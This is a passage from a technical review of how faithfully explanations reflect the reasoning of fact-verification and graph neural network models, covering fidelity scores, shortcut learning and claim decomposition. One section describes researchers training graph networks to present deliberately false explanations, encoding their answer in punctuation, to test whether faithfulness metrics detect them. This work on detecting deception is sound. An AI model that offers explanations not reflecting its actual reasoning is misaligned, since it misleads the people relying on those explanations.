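This reveals how the labels arose, but not what the network learned. If no other part of the graph contains a triangle, the network could recognise the house from its roof. A faithful explanation would then contain only the roof, but comparing it with the whole house would count it as incomplete. Faber and colleagues warned of such problems in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) likewise notes that a network may rely on a variant of the planted pattern or on something that tends to occur with it.

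Zitnik Lab's *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* lists three ways that comparing explanations with a planted answer can fail. Several patterns may each be enough to determine the label, and the network may have learned only one of them. A weak network may use none of these patterns. And on some datasets, choosing nodes or edges at random can recover the planted answer. The first two problems could also affect newer benchmarks such as *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025). That benchmark uses real molecules, but its known rationales explain the molecules' labels, not a network's predictions.

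Some evidence supports the usual scores. On three datasets with planted answers, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that a score combining necessity and sufficiency correlated strongly with how well explanations matched those answers. It concludes that researchers can use the score with good confidence when no planted answer exists. However, this result supports the score only if the networks had learned the planted patterns, which is the assumption in dispute.

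### What graph fidelity scores overlook

The scores for graph explanations also depend on how the experimenter changes the graph. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* proves that, for some networks and graphs, choosing different changes can move a score across its entire range. In an experiment, changing the graph differently also altered the ranking of three networks, although the top two were only two or three points apart, about as much as scores varied between training runs.

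A more basic fault affects *necessity*, the graph counterpart of comprehensiveness. Experimenters usually measure it by deleting either the whole explanation or a random share of its edges. Suppose only one edge matters to the prediction. If the experimenter deletes each edge of the explanation with a probability of 0.3, the important edge disappears 30% of the time, whether the explanation has two edges or a hundred, so adding irrelevant edges doesn't lower the score.

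The paper's solution is to delete a fixed number of edges. If only one edge is important, deleting one at random would remove it half the time from an explanation with two edges, but only 1% of the time from one with a hundred. In a test on GSAT, a graph network that explains its own predictions, enlarging the explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% raised a standard necessity score from 18 to 21 but lowered the new score from 54 to 34.

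Comprehensiveness for text has the same fault. In the town-hall example with C and D as distractors, adding C to the rationale {A, B} would probably leave the rationale's score near 0.45, because D alone is no more useful than C and D together.

Some researchers combine sufficiency and necessity into one number with the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that a minimal explanation can score zero on such a measure even though it is enough to determine the label. For the town-hall claim with two routes, the rationale {A, B} scores 0.98 for sufficiency on Carton's scale but 0.03 for comprehensiveness, so the harmonic mean is about 0.06.

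Aiming for a perfect faithfulness score doesn't help either. *Reconsidering Faithfulness* proves that if a network can tell any two different graphs apart, the only perfectly faithful explanation of its label for a graph is the whole graph.

### Explanations known to be false

Schlichtkrull and colleagues' counting task and the question about the Welsh football club both gave experimenters a known answer for explanation methods to find. Azzolin and colleagues instead built graph networks whose explanations they knew to be false, then tested whether faithfulness scores could be used to reject those explanations.

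One of their datasets represents sentences as graphs of words, and the task is to predict sentiment. They made sure that every graph contained exactly one comma and one full stop, so neither could indicate the sentiment. They then trained three self-explaining networks, GSAT, DIR and SMGNN, to predict the sentiment while presenting punctuation as the explanation. Accuracy fell by two points or less, to between 82.3% and 82.8%. The networks must have used the words to predict the sentiment, then encoded the answer in their choice of punctuation mark. GSAT and DIR matched the intended explanations closely, with an F1 above 95, but SMGNN reached only 59.

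For each explanation, the researchers tried up to 50 changes to the graph. A sufficiency score rejected the explanation if any change outside it altered the prediction, and a necessity score rejected it if any change to the explanation left the prediction the same. An ideal score would have rejected nearly all the explanations.

| Score | What the test changes | SMGNN (% rejected) | GSAT (% rejected) | DIR (% rejected) |
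|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Removes everything outside the explanation | 8 | 51 | 50 |
| RFid− | Removes random edges outside it | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Suf | Replaces the rest with part of another graph | 14 | 7 | 12 |
| Fid+ | Removes the explanation | 44 | 19 | 9 |
| EST | Removes various combinations outside the explanation | 54 | 62 | 49 |

Fid− is the closest to sufficiency as DeYoung and colleagues define it. The earlier example with coloured nodes shows how it can miss a false explanation. The extractor selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and the green node otherwise. If it has selected green, removing everything else leaves no blue or red nodes. Blue still doesn't outnumber red, so the extractor selects green again. Because the prediction stays the same, the explanation passes.

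Azzolin and colleagues designed EST, the *extension sufficiency test*, to catch such cases. It keeps the explanation together with different combinations of the remaining nodes and edges, and records the largest change in the output. In the coloured graph, keeping the green and violet nodes with a few blue ones would make the extractor switch to violet, which would show that the explanation is false.

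EST rejected about half or more of the false explanations on the sentiment graphs and at least 94% on graphs of molecules and handwritten digits. It also distinguished between networks that had not been trained to deceive. On the sentiment graphs, it rejected 49.5% of the explanations from the network that selected punctuation and function words, but only 4.3% from the one that selected emotional words.

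Testing more combinations improves the results but takes longer. For a claim with 20 pieces of evidence and a rationale of five, there are 32,768 ways to keep or remove the other 15, and 50 trials would cover about 0.15% of them.

EST can also reject a faithful explanation, because some of the reduced graphs will be strange enough to change the output on their own. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a false explanation. And EST can't detect irrelevant material in an explanation. When GSAT was trained in the ordinary way on the sentiment graphs, it selected the entire sentence every time, and EST rejected none of its explanations. A verifier that presented all 20 pieces of evidence as its rationale for every claim would also pass.

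## Do verifiers combine the evidence or take shortcuts?

Even a perfect test of faithfulness would show only what a verifier relied on, which may be a *shortcut*, meaning a cue that predicts the verdict without the intended reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) looks for shortcuts by checking whether a model can answer from only part of a question.

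A verifier can take a shortcut by judging a multi-hop claim from its wording alone. It can also accept a claim because one sentence repeats many of its words, as Glockner's single-sentence models often did on MultiRC. A subtler shortcut is to match each part of the claim to a separate piece of evidence without checking that the pieces fit together.

### Judging the claim by its wording

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER's claims without any evidence. It labelled 61.7% of claims correctly, while always giving the same label would get 33.3% right. A leading verifier that read the evidence scored only about eight points higher than BERT.

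The cues came mostly from how annotators made claims false. In the training data, 83% of occurrences of "did not" and 90% of occurrences of "yet to" were in refuted claims. World knowledge explained little, since a simpler model scored 57.3% with pretrained word embeddings and 54.1% with randomly initialized ones.

The table shows how much the wording reveals about the label in three datasets. The FEVER figures come from *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), which used RoBERTa.

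| Dataset | Always the same label (%) | Claim only (%) | Claim and evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, three labels | 33.3 | 61.5 | 88.9 |
| FEVER, supported and refuted only | 50.0 | 79.1 | 92.2 |
| HoVer | 50.0 | 63.7 | 81.2 |
| FEVEROUS | 56 | 58 | – |

Most comparisons of rationale methods on FEVER use the two-label version, where a verifier can reach 79% without any evidence.

On HoVer, adding the evidence raised accuracy by 22 points for two-hop claims but only 15 for four-hop claims. Jiang and colleagues had tried to limit the cues in two-hop claims, for instance by ensuring that 60% of the negated claims they kept had no explicit negation word.

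On FEVEROUS, a claim's wording barely helps predict the verdict, so it is unlikely to explain SaGP's accuracy there. But when Aly and colleagues trained a model to predict from the claim alone whether the evidence would be sentences, table cells or both, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always giving the most common answer. A selector could use the wording in the same way to agree better with annotators without learning which evidence supports the claim.

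To test whether verifiers use the evidence, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each of 239 FEVER pairs. In one pair, the original claim is that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers, and the evidence is that he played for them for 13 seasons. The new claim is that he did play for the Lakers, and the new evidence is that he played only for the Giants. Each claim is supported by one piece of evidence and refuted by the other, so the claim's wording alone can't predict the verdict. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on the new ones.

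Schuster and colleagues then gave more weight in training to claims that broke the usual pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not". This raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric pairs to 61.6% but lowered it to 84.6% on FEVER. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trained BERT alongside a weak model, so that BERT gained less from cues the weak model had already learned. Accuracy on the symmetric pairs rose from 55.1% to 60.0%, but accuracy on FEVER again fell. Neither method brought accuracy on the symmetric pairs close to the original level on FEVER.

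### Using pieces without connecting them

Balancing the claims doesn't ensure that a verifier combines several pieces of evidence. The main tests of this come from question answering, especially HotpotQA, the source of HoVer's claims.

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a particular nature reserve protects. A reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, then find their former name in another. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied is about an animal, so the reader can skip the first step.

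In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a BERT model that reads each paragraph separately and returns its most confident answer. Its F1 was 67.1, close to the 69.8 of the best model at the time. On questions that link two paragraphs through a shared entity, people's F1 fell only from 87.4 with all ten paragraphs to 82.1 when one of the two linked paragraphs was missing.

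Min and colleagues examined 100 of these linking questions and judged that only 27 required several hops. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo example. Choosing distractors that fooled the single-paragraph model cut its F1 to 46.8, but retraining it on similar distractors brought the score back to 60.1.

These experiments show that a model *can* succeed without combining paragraphs. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, estimated how much of an existing model's score could come from what they call *disconnected reasoning*. Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. The test has three steps:

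1. Remove the first fact and record the model's answer and confidence.
2. Restore it, remove the second fact, and record them again.
3. Take the more confident answer. If it is correct, the model could have answered without connecting the facts.

When there are more than two facts, the test covers every way of dividing them into two groups. The five pieces in the Sardouk rationale would give 15 divisions.

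XLNet, a 2019 language model, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Only 17.5 points of this could not be achieved through disconnected reasoning, about the same as for a much simpler model. The estimate may understate how much the model connects facts, because a model that could answer from one fact might still connect both when it has them. It also penalises a model that fills in the missing fact from memory.

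Trivedi and colleagues also found that models could identify the evidence without connecting it. They trained XLNet on the divided inputs, and its combined selections had an F1 of 91.2 for the necessary paragraphs and 75.7 for the necessary sentences. High agreement with human annotations is therefore poor evidence of multi-hop reasoning.

Their remedy adds copies of each question with a necessary fact missing. The model gets credit only if it also recognises that these copies don't contain enough information. This lowered the answer F1 that a model could reach through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7. Rationale studies that leave out claims labelled "not enough information" don't directly train their verifiers to notice when a necessary fact is missing.

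*FactCG* (2025) adapts the test to fact verification. It takes supported claims from the WiCE dataset and removes one sentence from every set of evidence that annotators marked as sufficient. The remaining document should no longer support the claim, so a verifier that still accepts the claim probably didn't need the complete chain.

### What a faithful rationale shows when the verifier takes a shortcut

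The three-hop version of HoVer's Ford Fusion claim shows the consequences for rationales. According to the claim, the car was introduced for model year 2006, and the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season drives it in a NASCAR series. The human-marked rationale has three pieces:

- A: The Ford Fusion was introduced for the 2006 model year.
- B: Patrick Carpentier drove the Ford Fusion in the NASCAR series.
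- C: Carpentier was the 1997 CART Rookie of the Year.

Suppose four verifiers accept this claim for different reasons. The table gives invented values for their confidence in the label "supported". All four also receive distractors, which don't affect them. In the last test, the experimenter replaces Carpentier's name in B with another driver's, so the evidence no longer supports the claim.

| How the verifier decides | A, B and C | B alone | None of the three | Another driver in B | Faithful rationale | F1 against marks |
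|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connects B and C through Carpentier | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | A, B, C | 1.0 |
| Matches each part of the claim separately | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.95 | A, B, C | 1.0 |
| Notices that B repeats the claim's words | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | B | 0.5 |
| Uses the claim's wording | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | None | 0 |

A faithful rationale contains one sentence for the third verifier and no evidence for the fourth, so both rationales score badly against the human annotations.

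An extraction method trained on human marks might instead select A, B and C for the third verifier. That rationale would have a perfect F1, a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.45, even though the verifier used only B. Testing the verifier on B alone would reveal the mistake.

The second verifier's shortcut is harder to detect because it does use all three pieces of evidence. Its rationale is therefore faithful and matches the marks, and deleting the whole rationale has the same effect on both verifiers. Changing the driver's name distinguishes them most clearly, because the first verifier's confidence falls to 0.10 while the second's stays at 0.95. A set of sentences can't show whether the verifier connected them, so experimenters also need to alter the links between the pieces.

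A short rationale isn't always a sign of a shortcut, however. Under the FEVEROUS guidelines, evidence against one part of a claim is enough to refute all of it. If the Sardouk claim said "fifth" instead of "sixth", the table cells with her name and rank could refute it without the sentences about Lebanon and Seoul.

### Causal Walk: adjusting for bias along a path

Some shortcuts come from the wording of the evidence. *Causal Walk* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) reports that a standard sentence about a post being flagged appears 85 times in PolitiHop's training data, mostly with refuted claims. A verifier can learn to answer "refuted" whenever this sentence appears.

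Their method borrows *front-door adjustment* from the study of cause and effect. They assume that hidden habits in how people create the data influence both the input *G* (the claim and evidence) and the label *L*. They also assume that the input affects the label only through a reasoning path *r*, a sequence of pieces of evidence. The effect of the input is then

*P*(*L* | do(*G*)) = Σᵣ *P*(*r* | *G*) Σ_g *P*(*L* | *r*, *g*) *P*(*g*)

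Here "do" means setting the input deliberately, which breaks its usual association with those habits. The inner sum averages the path's predictions over many possible inputs *g*, not just the one it came from. Suppose the probability of "refuted" for a path is 0.9 when the flagged-post sentence is elsewhere in the evidence and 0.5 when it isn't, and 20% of inputs contain the sentence. The adjusted probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, whether or not the current input contains the sentence.

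Causal Walk approximates the formula as follows:

1. BERT processes the claim and each piece of evidence, and a graph network passes messages between them.
2. Starting from the claim, the model calculates the probability of moving from each node to every other. The probability of a path is the product of its steps.
3. The model keeps the three most probable paths, and a recurrent network reads the nodes of each in order.
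4. For the inner sum, it mixes in an average of typical training inputs, using five examples for each label.
5. It averages the resulting verdicts over the paths.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent. Hard PolitiHop replaces the distractors with misleading evidence written by GPT-4. Symmetric PolitiHop adds claims and evidence written by GPT-4 with the opposite verdicts.

| Model | PolitiHop | Hard PolitiHop | FEVER | Adversarial FEVER | Symmetric PolitiHop |
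|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, one continuous text | 76.0 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 59.1 | – |
| GEAR | 75.5 | 73.5 | 86.6 | 57.8 | 51.2 |
| Causal Walk without the adjustment | 77.0 | 77.0 | 87.9 | 60.9 | – |
| Causal Walk trained on human marks | 78.0 | 77.0 | 89.5 | 59.7 | – |
| Causal Walk | 80.0 | 79.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 57.0 |

Results were worse in every test where Zhang and colleagues removed the adjustment, but only slightly worse on PolitiHop. The PolitiHop scores are consistent with a test set of 200 claims, so a difference of three points would be six claims.

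In the most revealing test, Causal Walk scored 88.3% on the original pairs but 57.0% on the symmetric set. These scores are consistent with a symmetric set that is half original pairs and half new ones. If so, and if Causal Walk did equally well on the original pairs both times, it labelled only about 26% of the new pairs correctly. On the same assumptions, GEAR labelled about 13% correctly. Causal Walk seems to reduce reliance on the shortcut without eliminating it.

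The path resembles an ordered rationale, but it isn't guaranteed to be faithful. The recurrent network starts from a summary of all the evidence, so pieces outside the path can still affect the verdict, which conflicts with the assumption that the input acts only through the path. A path can also go through the flagged-post sentence itself.

Training the path on human marks lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues think this training concentrated the probabilities on too few steps, so mistakes accumulated on unfamiliar data. They measured the accuracy of verdicts, but not whether the paths match the human marks or whether the verdicts depend on the paths. The results therefore show better accuracy on altered data, but they don't show whether multi-hop reasoning improved.

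### RACE: using rationales to write opposite claims

Zhu, Si and colleagues (2023), in *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE*, change the training data instead of the verifier. Their method, RACE, uses rationales from CURE to decide which facts to alter. For a supported claim, it works like this:

1. **Explain.** CURE selects the important sentences and words in the evidence.
2. **Edit.** RACE finds names, dates, places and numbers among those words. It replaces some with others from the dataset and swaps people or organisations between pieces, changing every mention in the same way. A trained verifier then checks that the edited evidence refutes the original claim.
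3. **Generate.** A language model writes ten claims that the edited evidence should support. RACE steers it to use at least one of the selected entities from each piece.
4. **Filter.** The verifier keeps claims that the *original* evidence refutes. RACE chooses the one closest to the original claim in meaning and entities.

In the Ford Fusion example, the edit could change the model year from 2006 to 2008. A new claim written from the edited text would then be false according to the original. For a refuted claim, RACE skips the editing and writes a new claim that the original evidence supports.

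The verifier then trains on claims that share the same evidence but have opposite verdicts. This should discourage it from judging by the evidence alone, as it could with the flagged-post sentence. Zhu and colleagues added the new claims to HoVer's training set and tested a RoBERTa verifier on nine datasets. The two RACE columns show results with claims written by a smaller and a larger version of T5.

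| Test set | No added claims (%) | RACE, smaller T5 (%) | RACE, larger T5 (%) | Claims written by ChatGPT, 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 82.6 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 80.1 |
| FEVER | 76.7 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 77.8 |
| FEVEROUS | 69.4 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 69.0 |
| PolitiHop | 48.7 | 52.9 | 47.1 | 44.5 |
| SciFact (science) | 62.8 | 65.4 | 62.8 | 60.6 |
| HealthVer (health) | 55.0 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 51.8 |
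| PubHealth (health) | 53.0 | 53.5 | 56.6 | 45.0 |
| FM2 (contrasting claims) | 61.5 | 62.2 | 61.2 | 50.7 |
| VitaminC (contrasting evidence) | 67.1 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 68.1 |

Most RACE scores are higher than the baseline, but the gains vary. The 4.2-point gain on PolitiHop is consistent with a difference of five claims out of 119, and the larger T5 lowered the score. The last two datasets are the most relevant to shortcuts because they were built to make shortcuts fail, and neither version of RACE raised the score on either dataset by as much as one point.

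The rationales seem to help choose useful entities. Without the requirement to include them, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 48.7% on PolitiHop and 59.0% on SciFact. But this comparison removes the requirement altogether, so it doesn't show whether CURE's choices are better than random entities from the same evidence.

Some of the new claims also need little multi-hop reasoning. One original claim is about the 1994 film *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and RACE's version dates the film to 1948 and names a fictional character as the director. A single sentence giving the film's year and director is enough to refute it. RACE therefore offers some evidence that verifiers became more accurate on new data, but little that they learned to combine evidence.

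### Do current language models need every hop?

The models in these experiments are old, and current language models reason far better. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on question answering. It kept the questions that a model answered correctly with all the evidence, then removed the evidence for one hop at a time.

Their *behavioral necessity rate* (BNR) is the average share of hops whose removal stops the model from giving the correct answer. If a question has three hops and only one removal leads to a wrong answer, its BNR is one third. As a control, they removed a similar amount of irrelevant text. The table shows averages across the three models.

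| Benchmark | BNR (%) | All evidence: correct (%) | Irrelevant text removed: correct (%) | One hop removed: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

On HotpotQA, models that had answered correctly still did so after about five out of six removals. They may have remembered the answer, reached it another way or guessed from the remaining text. The last two benchmarks include false chains of evidence designed to block shortcuts, but even there about half of the removals made no difference.

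Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions. They replaced real entities with invented ones, so that models couldn't recall the answers, and split some facts into premises that a model has to combine. They also added complete chains leading to wrong answers. For example, if the correct chain follows a manuscript by a man's son to one museum, a competing chain follows a manuscript by his nephew to another.

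BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions correctly. A smaller experiment with 73 questions separated the effects of the changes. Rewriting the correct chain raised BNR from 23.3% to 57.9% and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 94.9% to 93.0%. Adding the competing chains raised BNR to 91.3% and lowered accuracy to 82.8%.

These models can therefore use evidence for every hop when a question offers few shortcuts, but their high scores on standard benchmarks don't show that they did so on those benchmarks. Performance depends heavily on the model and the length of the text. On 216 rebuilt questions with contexts of up to 575,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5 averaged 82.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5% and the weakest of 16 models 26.1%.

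Tao and colleagues caution that BNR doesn't show what a model used internally. A model might combine all the evidence when it is available but rely on memory when a piece is missing. Its BNR would then be low even though it took no shortcut on the full input. A high BNR also needs careful interpretation, because deleting part of the correct chain can leave a complete wrong chain for the model to follow.

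The study doesn't test verdicts on claims, where a model choosing between two labels would be right half the time by chance after a deletion. But most of the datasets in rationale research draw on Wikipedia, which is well covered in language models' training data. If a model based its verdict on that training instead of the evidence supplied, a faithful rationale would contain none of that evidence.

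## How do language models lay out their evidence and reasoning?

SaGP and CURE fit masks to a verifier's internal representations. Researchers who use a large language model as the verifier often can't do this, because many companies sell access to a model's text output but not to its internals. Many researchers instead have the model write out its evidence and reasoning as a list of smaller claims, a program, a set of passages for each fact, or a graph in text form.

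These formats are easier to read than a mask, but their faithfulness depends on how the system gets from the written steps to the verdict. The results of the steps determine the verdict if software computes it from them, but a verdict that the model writes after the steps may depend little on them.

### Splitting a claim into sub-claims

*Claim decomposition* means splitting a claim into *sub-claims* for a verifier to check separately. In the four-hop version of HoVer's Ford Fusion claim, the first sentence describes the car as the model Trevor Bayne drives, and the second refers to the car only as "it". If a system splits the claim into these two sentences, the verifier can't determine from the second one which car "it" is.

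Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking*, found this problem in HoVer claims that GPT-3.5 had decomposed. One claim was that the producer of the album *Arabia Mountain* co-wrote a song that Lily Allen sang. The sub-claims referred to the producer and the song only as "the man" and "this song". GPT-3.5 judged it false that "the man" had produced the album, so the system labelled the whole claim as refuted, although the evidence supports it.

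Plain decomposition made little difference overall. With the correct evidence supplied, it scored an F1 of 72.7 on two-hop claims, 66.3 on three-hop claims and 60.9 on four-hop claims. GPT-3.5 scored 73.5, 65.1 and 59.0 when it judged each claim whole.

Many systems support a claim only if every sub-claim passes, so each sub-claim can change the verdict, but errors accumulate. Suppose a claim has four sub-claims and the verifier judges each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If all four are true, the system supports the claim only about 41% of the time. If exactly one is false, the system refutes about 90 of every 100 such claims. In about 10 of those 90, it has missed the false sub-claim and rejected a true one, so the verdict is right but the sub-claim judgments give the wrong reason for it.

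### Running a claim as a program

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, keep the parts of a claim connected by turning it into a program. Their system, ProgramFC, uses Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on code. Codex receives 20 claims with handwritten programs, then writes a program for a new claim. The Ford Fusion claim is one of the 20 examples. Its program has five steps, shown here with the results they should give:

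| Step | Function | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | Which model of car does Trevor Bayne drive? | Ford Fusion |
| 2 | Verify | [Answer to step 1] came out for the 2006 model year | True |
| 3 | Question | Who was the 1997 CART Rookie of the Year? | Patrick Carpentier |
| 4 | Verify | [Answer to step 3] drives the model of car Bayne drives in the NASCAR series | True |
| 5 | Predict | Step 2 and step 4 | Supported |

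An interpreter runs the steps in order and inserts earlier answers into later steps. It sends the Question and Verify steps to FLAN-T5, another language model, and uses logic to work out the Predict step. The executed steps therefore produce the verdict, so if step 2 came out false, the verdict would have to be "refuted".

The program doesn't control how FLAN-T5 carries out each step, though. Step 4 describes the car again instead of inserting the answer to step 1, so FLAN-T5 has to identify the car a second time and could choose a different one.

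FLAN-T5 can also answer without using the evidence. When Pan and colleagues ran ProgramFC with no evidence, FLAN-T5 had to rely on what it had learned in training. F1 on HoVer fell to between 52.9 and 54.3, only slightly better than guessing, but the programs still ran and produced verdicts. A reader who saw only the program and its results couldn't tell whether FLAN-T5 had used any evidence.

A program can also follow the format without breaking the claim down. For a claim about the composer Richard Strauss, Codex wrote a single Verify step that repeated the whole claim.

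With the correct evidence, ProgramFC helped mainly on the longest claims:

| Method | Two hops (F1) | Three hops (F1) | Four hops (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 judging the whole claim | 73.7 | 65.7 | 58.1 |
| ProgramFC, one program | 74.1 | 66.1 | 65.7 |
| ProgramFC, majority vote of five programs | 75.7 | 68.5 | 66.8 |

Voting raises the score but complicates the explanation, because the five programs may take different routes or disagree.

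The format lets people find mistakes. Pan and colleagues had annotators examine 300 claims that ProgramFC got wrong. The program was faulty for 29% of the two-hop claims and 77% of the four-hop claims. In the remaining cases, the program was correct but FLAN-T5 failed to carry it out. One faulty program, for a claim that two films are *not* both documentaries about food, left out the "not", which reversed the verdict.

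The format has outlasted Codex. *CECOR* (2026), for example, uses similar programs to create training data for correcting factual errors.

### Placeholders for unknown names

Huang and colleagues use placeholders to keep track of people and things that a claim describes but doesn't name. Their system, GraphFC, has GPT-3.5 turn the claim into *triples*, each made up of two entities and a relation. The Lily Allen claim becomes:

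- *x₁* was sung by Lily Allen.
- *x₂* produced *Arabia Mountain*.
- *x₂* co-wrote *x₁*.

GraphFC checks triples with no placeholders first, then those with one, then those with two. In this example, it identifies *x₁* as the song "Littlest Things" and *x₂* as Mark Ronson, then checks whether Ronson co-wrote the song. It labels a claim as supported only if every triple passes.

With the correct evidence, GraphFC had F1 scores of 77.9, 70.4 and 71.4 on two-, three- and four-hop claims. These scores are higher than ProgramFC's, but the two systems use different language models.

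The placeholders ensure that the producer and the co-writer are the same person, which a plain list of sub-claims doesn't. GraphFC also turns the evidence into triples and selects the relevant ones for each check, but GPT-3.5 receives the full evidence text too, so each check isn't limited to the selected triples. When Huang and colleagues supplied only the evidence triples, performance fell, so the full text contributed something the triples lacked.

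*GraphCheck* (2025) also represents claims as graphs of entities and relations. One version first tries to judge the claim directly, before using the graph, and this improved results for every number of hops. But when the verdict comes from the direct judgement, no chain of checked steps supports it.

### Checking one fact at a time

ProgramFC plans all its steps before it has any answers. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fact in Fragments*, instead extract one *atomic fact*, a small statement that a verifier can check separately, and use the result to write the next. Their system, AFEV, uses GPT-3.5 and repeats these steps:

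1. GPT-3.5 writes the next atomic fact, using the claim and the results so far.
2. A search finds five candidate sentences, and a second model keeps the best two.
3. GPT-3.5 labels the fact and gives a one-sentence reason. It receives the two sentences, the original claim and a similar claim with its answer.
4. If the facts cover the whole claim, GPT-3.5 combines the results into a verdict. Otherwise, the process starts again.

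For the Ford Fusion claim, AFEV could first establish that Bayne drives a Ford Fusion, then name that car in the fact about the Rookie of the Year.

The paper's example is a HoVer claim that an ambassador of a Catalan football club appeared in the film *Kickboxer: Retaliation* and won both the Ballon d'Or and the FIFA World Player of the Year award. The reason for the first fact identifies the club as FC Barcelona, so the second fact can name it. The third fact includes the name Lionel Messi, which came from the reason for the second.

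Zheng and colleagues present this as a success, but the Barcelona ambassador in that film is Ronaldinho. Messi also won both awards, so the third fact could pass with the wrong person in it. Reusing names from earlier steps keeps the steps connected, but it also repeats any mistakes in those names.

The two sentences retrieved for each fact look like a rationale, but AFEV hardly needs them:

| Version of AFEV | Accuracy on HoVer (%) |
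|---|---|
| Complete | 78.87 |
| All facts extracted at once | 77.66 |
| No retrieved evidence | 77.35 |
| No retrieved evidence and no similar claim | 77.16 |
| No decomposition | 77.04 |

Removing both the evidence and the similar claim lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. GPT-3.5 must therefore have reached most of its correct verdicts without the retrieved sentences, and it may often have ignored them when it had them.

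The 77.16% is surprisingly high, because GPT-3.5 scored between 59.0 and 73.5 in the experiments by Huang and colleagues even when it had the correct evidence. Zheng and colleagues don't explain how it could do better from memory, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

More recent systems divide such work among agents. *ReflectFact* (2026), which evaluates its method on HoVer and EX-FEVER, describes agent-based verification as more transparent than asking a model only for a label. Readers get more steps to inspect, but AFEV's results suggest that a step can cite evidence and still come from the model's memory.

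### When does decomposition help?

Studies disagree about whether decomposing a claim into sub-claims improves verification. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* tests two possible reasons: whether each sub-claim comes with its own evidence, and whether the labels on the sub-claims are reliable.

The researchers used rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. GPT-3.5 split 399 of these claims into 1,169 sub-claims, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified. They also marked the smallest set of sentences that justified the label, taken from news articles published within two days of the event.

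Qwen3-14B then judged the whole claims. In the baseline, it received each claim with all its evidence and no sub-claims. In the *repeated* layout, all the evidence was repeated after each sub-claim. In the *aligned* layout, each sub-claim came only with the sentences marked for it. The researchers also varied the labels on the sub-claims. They left out claims whose overall label was "unverified".

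The baseline F1 was 56.4. The table gives the F1 with sub-claims:

| Evidence | No sub-claim labels | Labels predicted by Qwen3-14B | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 58.1 | 43.4 | 58.7 |
| Aligned | 54.9 | 59.6 | 62.7 |

Decomposition helped Qwen3-14B most when the model had both aligned evidence and correct labels, with a statistically significant gain of 6.3 points. With aligned evidence but no labels, it scored slightly below the baseline. With correct labels and repeated evidence, it gained 2.3 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. It scored worst with repeated evidence and predicted labels, the easiest combination to set up in practice.

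The researchers also tried repeated evidence without labels on two other datasets. F1 fell from 75.5 to 68.8 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and from 73.7 to 72.5 on COVID-Fact, where the difference could be due to chance.

The best score is an upper limit because people supplied both the labels and the aligned evidence. The scores with predicted labels are less certain than the others because, based on the percentages in the paper, they appear to come from a test set with only 55 true or false claims. The other scores come from the full dataset, which has 274.

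The researchers conclude that a sub-claim verifier should answer "unverified" when in doubt, because a wrong label does more harm, but their evidence is weak. A graph neural network labeled 35% of sub-claims "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen3-14B. But with aligned evidence, the network's labels led to an F1 of 58.4, slightly below the 59.6 with Qwen3-14B's labels. The network also identified only 4% of the false sub-claims.

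One claim in the dataset shows why the rule for combining sub-claims matters. The claim is that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people has crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The plane was carrying 150 people, so one of the four sub-claims is false, but the correct label for the whole claim is "true" because the main news was right. ProgramFC and GraphFC would each refute the claim if they checked the number correctly.

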